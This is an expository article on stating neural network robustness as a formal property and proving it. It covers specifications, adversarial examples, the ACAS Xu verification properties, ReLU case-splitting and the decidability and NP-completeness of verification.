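# Stating the robustness of neural networks as a formal property over continuous inputs

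## What a formal specification is, and why image recognition lacks one

A neural network is robust if small changes to its input leave its answer unchanged. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use them to find pedestrians in camera images, advise aircraft and detect malware, where a wrong answer can do harm. Computer scientists have therefore extended formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a system does what it should, from ordinary software and hardware to neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks.

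A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has managed to state exactly what it means for a network to recognise images correctly. Robustness is a weaker requirement, but people can state it exactly, which is partly why they try to prove it instead.

### Sorting, a task with a specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". Sorting a list of numbers shows what such a statement looks like. Let the program receive a list $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and return a list $b$. The precondition $P(a)$, the condition one assumes of the input, is that every entry of $a$ is a number. The postcondition $Q(a,b)$, the condition one then requires of the output, has two parts:

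$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n, \quad\text{and every value occurs in } b \text{ exactly as often as in } a.$$

It is easy to remember the ordering and forget the rearrangement. Without the rearrangement, a program that returns $n$ zeros for every list of length $n$ meets the specification, and a proof of its correctness would be perfectly valid. With both parts in place, the whole specification is

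$$\forall a.\; P(a) \Rightarrow Q(a, \mathrm{sort}(a)).$$

The symbol $\forall$, "for all", makes the formula cover every possible list, whereas testing the program on a thousand lists checks only those thousand. A single list that meets $P$ and violates $Q$ is a counterexample and makes the formula false. The formula places no requirement on lists that fail $P$, so if one of the entries is the word "seven", the program may do anything.

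Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition, a call to the program and a postcondition, in that order, following the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. In one of his examples, the precondition is $x \le 0.1$, the program computes $r = x + 1$, and the postcondition is $r \le 1$. The property fails at $x = 0.1$, where $r$ is 1.1. Tightening the precondition to $x \le 0$ makes the property true without changing the program, so a reader who meets a proved property should look at the precondition first.

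For each list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies the sorting specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call such a specification complete, and call it partial if some inputs allow several outputs. The sorting specification applies to a program regardless of how it was produced. Researchers have trained neural networks to sort, and the survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, notes that the traditional complete specifications apply to those networks too. The difficulty with images therefore comes from the task rather than from neural networks as such.

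### A classifier as a function on numbers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Mathematically it is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$, which takes $n$ real numbers and returns $m$ scores, one for each class. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a picture has 28 × 28 pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so $n = 784$ and $m = 10$. The answer is the class with the highest score:

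$$\mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

Scores of 0.3 and 0.7 give class 2. A tie for the top score would need a separate rule, but Albarghouthi assumes that there are no ties.

Between input and output the network alternates two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies its inputs by constants and adds constants, all of them fixed in training. An activation function then bends the result. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU,

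$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x),$$

which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. A network with one affine step and one ReLU might compute $\max(0, 2x+1)$: zero for every $x$ up to $-\tfrac12$, then a straight line of slope 2. Larger ReLU networks have the same character in many dimensions. They are piecewise linear, flat facets joined at creases.

For such networks, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives what is now the usual definition. A specification is a pair of predicates (conditions that are true or false for each choice of values), $\Phi$ on the input and $\Psi$ on the output. The verification problem is whether $\Psi(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ that satisfies $\Phi$, and a verifier is a program that answers this question with a certificate or a counterexample. This form is narrower than the one for sorting, where the postcondition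 had to compare the output with the input, because $\Psi$ applies only to the output.

Talk of small changes also needs a measure of distance. One common measure takes the largest change of any single number,

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|,$$

and another is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ε-ball around an input $x$ is the set of all $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most ε. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the new picture lies at distance 0.1 from the old one by the largest-change measure and at distance 2.8 by the Euclidean one, so a value of ε means nothing until the measure is fixed.

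Albarghouthi uses the largest-change measure, with ε = 0.1, to formalise the idea that a digit should keep its label when it is made slightly brighter or darker. His formula lets each pixel change independently, so it also covers images in which one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens.

### An attempt to specify a pedestrian

Suppose that $f$ receives a camera image and answers yes or no to the question whether it contains a pedestrian. The specification one would like is

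$$\forall x.\; f(x) = \text{yes} \iff \mathrm{Ped}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{Ped}$ is a predicate over pixel values, true for exactly those arrays that show a pedestrian. The rest of the formula is trivial. Everything depends on filling in $\mathrm{Ped}$.

Salay and Czarnecki try to specify what a pedestrian is. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian, so this condition is close to sufficient. It is not necessary, because a pedestrian may sit in a wheelchair, lack an arm or have their head hidden behind something. Being under eight feet tall is close to necessary but far from sufficient. Many objects meet the height condition but not the first one, and they include most of the difficult cases.

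The gap is the smaller problem. Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in first-order logic:

$$\mathrm{Object}(I) \land \exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in I.\; \mathrm{Leg}(l) \land \mathrm{Leg}(l') \land \mathrm{Torso}(t) \land \dots$$

with further clauses for the arms, the head and their connection. This looks like mathematics, but $\mathrm{Leg}$ and $\mathrm{Torso}$ have no definition over pixels either. One unspecified concept has given way to several. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem: the language lacks a vocabulary that connects to the input. The height condition suffers from it too, since a pixel array contains brightness values and no feet, and the height of a figure in the picture depends on how far away it stood. Even on its own terms the formula departs from the English sentence. As printed, it contains no clause for the upright posture, and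 its clause for connected parts covers the legs, the torso and the arms but leaves out the head.

Could more effort close the gap? Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, a proposal for verifying perception with the help of simulators, argue that it would be self-defeating. They write the specification of a driving network with its blanks showing:

$$\forall x \in\, ?,\quad \Phi?\,(f(x)).$$

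The blank after $\in$ stands for the set of realistic pictures. Every array of pixel values is an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The blank after $\Phi$ stands for the requirement that the car avoids all pedestrians in $x$, and checking it requires knowing where those pedestrians are. Anyone who could extract their positions from the pixels without error would already have solved the task the network is meant to perform. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) similarly argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that, given a formula for all the possible positions, shapes and orientations of stop signs, one could program a detector from it without machine learning.

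Sorting avoids this circularity because checking that a list is sorted is a different task from producing one. For a yes-or-no classifier the two tasks are the same, since evaluating $\mathrm{Ped}(x)$ already gives the answer. This does not prove that a specification is impossible, because a formula could be exact but far too slow to evaluate, and a fast network would then still be useful. But nobody has offered such a formula. Xie and colleagues describe the task as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and colleagues, calls it hard, "perhaps even impossible" where it involves a version of the Turing test, and proposes specifying the whole vehicle instead.

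Salay and Czarnecki reject the use of a training set, the labelled pictures from which the network learns, as a substitute for a specification. The set is finite, whereas a specification is valuable because it constrains infinitely many inputs at once. The set also may not represent the pictures that the car will encounter, and the dangerous cases are often the rare ones.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, recommends methods for checking software. Salay and Czarnecki also counted how many of these remain usable without a specification, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. About half do (0.50 for verification methods, 0.52 for testing), even if people can read and understand the program. They therefore advise against using machine learning for any requirement that has a complete specification, and recommend programming it instead. They think "detect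 obstacles within 10 metres" can be completely specified, given suitable sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot.

### ACAS Xu, where the inputs have a meaning

Engineers can state rules for some networks. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified avionics, so they explored neural networks as a smaller replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting 45 ReLU networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of one of five previous advisories with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

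Each network takes five numbers:

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance to the other aircraft, the intruder | feet |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, relative to one's own heading | radians |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to one's own heading | radians |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | own speed | feet per second |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder | feet per second |

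It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The option with the lowest score is selected, whereas classifiers usually select the highest.

With inputs like these, the vocabulary that pixels lack is already in place. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote down rules for it, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Property 3 is a good specimen. In words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition is

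$$\rho \in [1500, 1800],\;\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\;\; \psi \in [3.10, \pi],\;\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,\;\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,$$

and the postcondition is that some other advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

In the specification, "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees to either side. "Moving towards" means on a heading within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite of one's own, which would be a difference of $\pi$ radians. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so the property covers encounters less than a second before the aircraft would meet.

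The translation also leaves out some nearly head-on cases. Angles in ACAS Xu run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so an intruder whose heading is $-3.12$ is as close to head-on as one whose heading is $3.12$, but the formula covers only the positive value.

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They also ran their verifier on 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remained until the loss of vertical separation. The search took just under eight hours in total and found no counterexample. Because the search is exhaustive, this proves that the property holds for all 42 networks, barring rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic.

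Property 8 failed on an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the behaviour was judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far off. The counterexamples were therefore treated as evidence of a problem with the rule.

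Even with five well-understood inputs, writing the property takes an expert, who can still get it wrong. Albarghouthi, who discusses the same networks, sides with those who think specification is harder than verification. But the engineers could at least write the property in terms of the network's inputs, which include the intruder's distance. A vision network receives an image and has to compute a pedestrian's distance from it.

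### Adversarial examples

The requirement that researchers eventually settled on for images grew out of a failure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began from an expectation that few people would have disputed. A small perturbation of a picture cannot change the category of the object in it, so a network that recognises objects well should not change its answer either. To test this they took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

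$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{class}(f(x+r)) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition ensures that the changed picture is still a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute in general, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a standard optimiser. The optimiser balanced the size of $r$ against the network's loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the label $l$.

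"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found small changes that caused misclassification for every network and every sample tested. AlexNet, a prominent image network of the time, classified a set of pictures correctly but labelled them "ostrich" after changes too small for a person to notice. The paper called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

On MNIST, one network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on its training digits and misclassified 1.64% of unseen ones. Changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise did less damage even when it was much larger. With noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right.

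Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. A tester could therefore try thousands of noisy copies of a digit, see the right label on nearly all of them, and still miss a nearby picture that the network gets wrong. Some adversarial examples also mislead networks other than the one they were built against. Those built against a network with 200 units per layer misled a network with 100 units per layer in 20.3% of cases, and those built against the smaller network misled the larger one in 6.6%. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 misled neither network, although it changed the pictures more.

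A long exchange of attacks and defences followed. Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the problem was still unresolved, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies it in the type of network most common in image recognition.

### Requiring the same answer nearby

The expectation that failed in 2013 has a useful form. It concerns two pictures and whether they get the same label, and it leaves open what the label should be. Xie and colleagues write it, for a given picture $x^*$, a distance function $d$ and a bound ε, in a form equivalent to

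$$\forall x.\;\; d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x^*)).$$

Every symbol in this line has an exact meaning over pixel values. The precondition is that $x^*$ lies in the ε-ball. The postcondition compares the label of $x$ with the label the network gives to $x^*$, so nobody has to define a pedestrian, a leg or a torso. A person still has to judge that pictures this close together show the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues took this to be normally true of imperceptibly small changes.

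Cordeiro and colleagues describe robustness as a property that yields a formal specification. They add that a network cannot learn it from data alone, because the formula quantifies over pictures that are in no data set. The specification is very partial, since a network that answers "ostrich" to every input satisfies it around every picture and for every ε. If a network mistakes the pedestrian in $x^*$ for a lamp post, the property requires it to make the same mistake throughout the ball.

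## How a property over continuous inputs differs from a property of a discrete program

The robustness formula has the same form as the sorting specification, but the proofs are quite different. To prove a hand-written program correct, people use what they know about its variables and loops. People usually can't interpret the variables of a trained network, so verifiers rely on the geometry of the input space instead.

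### Variables with and without a purpose

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine computes the factorial, and Albarghouthi starts the history of program proof there. A modern version of the routine sets $r = 1$ and $i = 1$. As long as $i \le n$, it multiplies $r$ by $i$ and then adds 1 to $i$. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop:

$$r = (i-1)!$$

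The statement $r = (i-1)!$ is true at the start, because $0! = 1$. If it is true before some pass, the multiplication turns $r$ into $i!$, and adding 1 to $i$ makes the statement true again. The loop stops when $i = n+1$, and then $r = n!$. This short argument by induction covers infinitely many values of $n$.

Whoever finds the invariant has to know that $r$ holds the product so far. The units of a trained network seldom have a job that anyone could describe in this way. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small ReLU networks with the same layout: two inputs, three hidden units and one output. One of them computes

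$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, -x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, so the output is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a reader can prove this by hand. The other network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. Its outputs are close to the maximum for the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), where it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. But for (−5, −3) all three hidden units are zero, so the network returns 0.07, the constant in its last step, instead of the maximum, −3.

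Albarghouthi points out that proofs about networks still follow Turing's style, with a lemma for each operation and an argument that joins them. For a unit with opaque weights, however, the lemma can usually give only a range of values. Proofs also rarely need induction. Most networks contain no loops, and a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, repeats its step once per word, so one can write out all the repetitions before running the network.

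### Passed tests and their neighbours

A calendar program that handles 1899 and 1901 correctly may still get 1900 wrong. But a tester can read the code, find the conditions about divisibility by 4, 100 and 400, and try a year for each case.

A network's scores vary continuously, so sufficiently close inputs get similar scores. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, note that feed-forward and convolutional networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $M$, the output never changes by more than $M$ times the change in the input. If the margin (the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score) is $m$ at the tested input and has Lipschitz constant $M$, the network gives the same answer at every input closer than $m/M$ to the tested one. One test, together with a known value of $M$, therefore covers infinitely many inputs, which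 no single test of the calendar program does.

The difficulty is to find a useful $M$. One of Anderson and colleagues' examples has a single input $x$ and two classes, with the scores

$$s_0 = 2\max(0, x-1) + \max(0, 2x+1) + 1, \qquad s_1 = -\max(0, x-1) + \max(0, 2x+1) + 2.$$

Subtracting gives the margin of class 1:

$$s_1 - s_0 = 1 - 3\max(0, x-1).$$

The network therefore assigns class 1 to every $x$ below 4/3 and a different class to every $x$ above it. Anderson and colleagues use the example to show that the network is robust on $[-1, 1]$ but not on $[-1, 2]$. A tester who tries only whole numbers sees −1, 0 and 1 pass and 2 fail, but can't tell where between 1 and 2 the class changes.

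At $x = 0$ the margin is 1. Adding up the weights bounds the slope of $s_0$ by 4 and the slope of $s_1$ by 3, so the slope of their difference is at most $M = 7$. This bound guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of 1/7, but it actually stays the same up to a distance of 4/3, more than nine times as far. Without such a bound, a passed test guarantees nothing about other inputs, and the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described show that even many passed tests can be misleading.

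### Counting the neighbours of one picture

A digital picture is not really continuous. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values, which the software divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. If every pixel may change by at most 8/255, it can move up to eight steps in either direction or stay where it is, which makes 17 possible values. A picture of 784 pixels then has up to

$$17^{784} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{964}$$

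neighbours, counting the picture itself. The number is an upper limit because a pixel cannot become darker than black. A black pixel has only nine possible values, so an entirely black picture has $9^{784}$ neighbours, about $10^{748}$.

Enumeration works well for some discrete systems. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe model checking, which explores all the states of a finite model. Two traffic lights with three colours each have nine joint states, and a program can check almost instantly that no reachable state has both lights green. Enumeration is infeasible for the picture. A computer that had evaluated $10^{18}$ pictures per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

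Researchers therefore replace the grid of possible pictures with the whole box around it, so that each pixel may take any real value within the bound. If the network gives the same answer throughout the box, it does so at every grid point too (leaving aside rounding in the network's own arithmetic). The converse does not always hold. In the one-dimensional example, the property is true of every whole number in $[-1, 1.5]$ but false on the full interval, because $x = 1.4$ gets class 0. A counterexample from the box may likewise be a picture that no 8-bit file can store, so researchers have to round it to the grid and run the network again before calling it a failure on a real picture.

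The larger set is easier to reason about. Consider a single affine score $w \cdot x + b$. Within the box it can change by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

a sum of 784 terms that settles the matter for all $10^{964}$ pictures. This particular shortcut works on the grid as well, since the corners of the box are grid points. The real advantage appears when ReLUs cut the box into pieces with slanted sides, whose corners usually lie between the grid points. Finding the real point with the highest score in such a piece is a linear program, which algorithms solve in polynomial time. Finding the best grid point is an integer program, a kind of problem that is NP-hard in general.

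### Cutting the input space into linear pieces

Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it returns zero. Once one fixes which units are on, the rest of the network is affine. Bollig's opaque network becomes readable this way. With all three hidden units on, its output is

$$0.9943\,x_1 - 0.0019\,x_2 + 0.07,$$

which is nearly $x_1$. With only the third unit off, it is

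$$-0.0048\,x_1 + 0.9972\,x_2 + 0.07,$$

which is nearly $x_2$. All three encouraging tests fall into these two pieces. With all units off the output is 0.07, and that piece contains (−5, −3). Three units allow eight on/off patterns, but only six occur here, because the units switch along three lines through the origin, and three such lines divide the plane into six sectors.

A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ activation patterns, each of which applies on a region defined by linear inequalities. To prove robustness, a verifier can check, for each pattern, whether any point in both the region and the ε-ball gives another class a score at least as high as the original class's. For the largest-change distance, these conditions are all linear, so each pattern requires only one linear program per rival class. If none of these finitely many programs has a solution, the property holds for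 all of the infinitely many real inputs in the ball.

The list can still be very long. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* reports that the number of cases also explodes in practice when a general-purpose solver receives the ReLUs as plain either-or conditions, so this approach works only for very small networks. The Reluplex algorithm instead extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input during the search. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

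Many current verifiers use branch and bound. A fast approximate method first computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the problem is solved, however many units remain undecided. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, creates a subproblem for each of its two states and tries again. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* lists search-tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 for five benchmark networks, far below $2^k$. Small ε-balls reduce the search because many units stay on or stay off throughout the ball.

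### Robustness as a formula of linear arithmetic

The case split has a counterpart in logic. Linear real arithmetic is a language for statements about real numbers that allows addition, multiplication by fixed rational numbers, comparison, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. It does not allow one variable to multiply another. Bollig translates a ReLU unit with inputs $x_j$ and output $y$ into

$$\exists z.\;\; z = b + \sum_j a_j x_j \;\land\; \big((z \le 0 \land y = 0) \lor (z > 0 \land y = z)\big).$$

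These formulas, joined with "and", describe the whole network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that the resulting formula grows only linearly with the network. With the largest-change distance, the ε-ball adds two inequalities per pixel. With the Euclidean distance, the property involves squares, so it cannot be expressed in this language.

Linear real arithmetic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a sentence in it is true. Bollig proves this by representing each real number as an infinite binary string. An automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, can read three such strings in parallel and check that the third number is the sum of the other two. Similar automata check comparisons. "And", "or", "not" and "there exists" correspond to operations that build new automata from old ones, and a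 sentence is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some string. The proof must also handle numbers with two binary expansions, such as 6.5, which is both 110.1000… and 110.0111….

Verification is undecidable for ordinary programs in general, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. This is because programs can loop, and verification becomes undecidable for networks too if they are allowed to loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks that receive their own output as the next input, and finds that four units per layer are enough for Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. If the number of rounds has a fixed limit, one can write them out as a single deep network, and verification is decidable again.

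The translation also depends on treating the weights as known constants. Wurm considers faults in the memory that stores the weights, so both weights and activations are unknown. Each unit then multiplies two unknowns, and the formula is no longer linear. Verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if every unit outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU.

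### NP-completeness

A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

*Reluplex* argues that the search for a counterexample is in NP because one can check a given input by running the network and looking at the output. But a real-valued input can have infinitely many digits, which makes it impossible to write down. Wurm describes a certificate that avoids this problem, in which one guesses the on/off pattern and the violated constraint, then solves a linear program whose solution has a manageable number of digits.

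To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, *Reluplex* turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to find truth values that make every clause true. The network receives one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not $x$" as $1 - x$. For a clause whose three parts have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, it computes

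$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The last unit adds up the values of all $n$ clauses. An input that produces the output $n$ is a solution to the formula, so a fast algorithm for verifying every network would also solve 3-SAT.

The inputs of a network are continuous, however, and 3-SAT knows only true and false. If every input is ½, every part of every clause is ½ as well, the three parts add up to 1.5, and each clause counts as satisfied. The network then returns $n$ even for a formula that has no solution. *Reluplex* tries to exclude such inputs by requiring

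$$\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon) \in [0, \varepsilon]$$

for a very small ε. As printed, this does not work: at $x = ½$ the expression is 0, which the requirement allows. Requiring the value to be exactly ε would repair it, since only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ reach that value. The theorem itself is sound. Wurm credits it to Katz and colleagues together with Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, who published a corrected proof in 2021.

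Wurm's own construction handles intermediate values differently. The unit pairs for "$a$" and "not $a$" are never both positive, and both are zero at ½. When every entry of the input is 0 or 1, the network counts the satisfied clauses exactly. For any other input, rounding each entry to 0 or 1 never lowers the score.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network is robust is the opposite question and is co-NP-complete. The two answers therefore differ in how easily others can check them. Running the network once on a counterexample confirms that it is not robust, whereas nobody knows a form of certificate that is short for every robust network.

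Results from 2026 suggest that natural restrictions are unlikely to make the problem easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer, if the networks can be deep. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that when random noise is applied to a network's weights, no verifier that is always right can be fast on average over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

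Wurm also cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer on networks that calculate with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. For specifications that refer to individual bits, verifying these networks is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Part of the added difficulty may come from the specifications, since they can express more than linear inequalities. Still, the result fits the experience with pictures, where the finite version of the problem is not easier either.

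### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1}$$

The graphs of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, have no straight pieces, so a verifier cannot split them into finitely many linear cases. The formula for a network that uses either function also contains the exponential function.

In the 1950s Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is equivalent to asking whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is $\ln(\max(0,x)+1)$.

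One direction of the proof is easy. To remove a sigmoid $y = \sigma(x)$ from the formula, one writes $(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x$, which is a statement in Tarski's language. In the other direction, Isac and colleagues use the activation functions to build a logarithm. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \ln(x+1) = \ln x.$$

A logarithm makes it possible to express multiplication, because $\ln(ab) = \ln a + \ln b$, and the two together are enough to reconstruct a version of Tarski's problem. NLReLU supplies the logarithm, and Isac and colleagues say that their proof currently needs it. So a positive answer to Tarski's question would show that verifying sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable, but a negative answer would not show that verifying networks with only these functions is undecidable. Other researchers have already proved decidability for sigmoidal networks with a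 single hidden layer.

The open question matters less if a small error is acceptable. Computing the range of a network's output up to a fixed tolerance is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise linear activations. Because of the tolerance, a result close to the specified limit may be inconclusive, so a specification for a sigmoid network should leave some margin.

### Continuity proofs for ordinary programs

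Some ordinary programs are also provably robust to small measurement errors in their inputs. In *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010), Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman gave rules for proving that a program computes a continuous function, and applied them to sorting, shortest-path and minimum-spanning-tree algorithms. *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), which they wrote with Navidpour, shows how to prove the stronger property that changing the inputs by $\delta$ changes the outputs by at most $K\delta$, where $K$ may depend on the size of the input but not on its values. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012) presents both kinds of proof together.

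Sorting is a discrete task in that it rearranges items, but it is also a Lipschitz function of the numbers, with $K = 1$ under the largest-change distance. Suppose every number in a list changes by at most δ, and let $b_k$ be the $k$-th smallest number before the change. At least $k$ numbers were no larger than $b_k$, so after the change they are no larger than $b_k + \delta$, and neither is the new $k$-th smallest number. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at least $b_k - \delta$, so each entry of the sorted list changes by at most δ.

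This proof depends only on what sorting does, while the rules of Chaudhuri and colleagues apply to the code itself. A branch "if $c$ then $A$ else $B$" is continuous if $A$ and $B$ are continuous and give the same result wherever a tiny change could flip the condition $c$. Many sorting programs compare two entries and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The comparison flips where the entries are equal, and swapping equal entries changes nothing. Loops are harder because a small change in the input can make the program follow a different path for many steps. Applying the rules then involves finding points at which the original run and the changed run agree again.

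Whether a program is continuous also depends on which output it returns. The length of the shortest route between two towns varies continuously with the lengths of the roads, but the route itself can switch abruptly when two routes are equally long. A classifier's scores vary continuously with its input, but its label, like the route, has to jump somewhere unless it is the same for every input.

The branch rule immediately proves that every ReLU network is continuous, regardless of its weights, because the two cases of a ReLU, $z$ and 0, agree at $z = 0$. This includes ReLU networks with adversarial examples, so the proof does not help distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. That requires knowing how steeply the scores change compared with the margin. For sorting, the constant 1 follows from the structure of the task, but a network's constant depends on thousands or millions of trained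 parameters. Bounds computed layer by layer can be far too cautious, like the bound of 7 in the one-dimensional example, where the margin never changes faster than 3.

Chaudhuri later worked with Anderson and colleagues on Charon, a tool that checks neural networks over regions of the input space. Charon first searches a region for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by enclosing all the region's possible outputs in a simple shape. If that fails too, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each half. A proof from Charon covers every point of the region, but a counterexample it reports may still satisfy the property by a small margin.

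## Stating robustness around one input

One way to state robustness around an input is to require the same label throughout an ε-ball. Other statements limit how far the scores may move, or how low the probability of the right class may fall. A network can meet some of these conditions and violate others around the same input. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) saw no consensus on how to define robustness to adversarial attacks. They proposed a general scheme that covers many existing formulations.

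### Admissible inputs, distance and target behaviour

The scheme defines failure. Given an input $x^*$, an adversary looks for an input $x$ that meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: $x \in \tilde X$, where $\tilde X$ is the set of inputs the adversary may use.
2. Distance: $D(\mu(x^*, x), \alpha)$, where $\mu$ measures how different the two inputs are. Usually $D$ requires $\mu(x^*, x) \le \alpha$.
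3. Target behaviour: $A(x^*, x, \beta)$, which is true if replacing $x^*$ by $x$ changes the network's behaviour by at least $\beta$.

If such an $x$ exists, the network has failed at $x^*$. Local robustness is the statement that there is none:

$$\forall x.\;\; x \in \tilde X \;\land\; D(\mu(x^*, x), \alpha) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg A(x^*, x, \beta).$$

The first two constraints form the precondition, and the negation of the third is the postcondition.

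Dreossi and colleagues translate two earlier formulations into these terms. Szegedy and colleagues search for the smallest change $r$ that gives a wrong label $l$. Admissibility is $x^* + r \in [0,1]^n$, the distance constraint is $\|r\|_2 \le \alpha$, and the target behaviour is $\mathrm{class}(f(x^* + r)) = l$. The adversary makes $\alpha$ as small as possible. The 2017 formulation by Madry and colleagues instead fixes a set of permitted changes, such as those of size at most $\epsilon$, and looks for the change with the highest loss. The target behaviour is a loss of at least $\beta$, and the adversary makes $\beta$ as large as possible.

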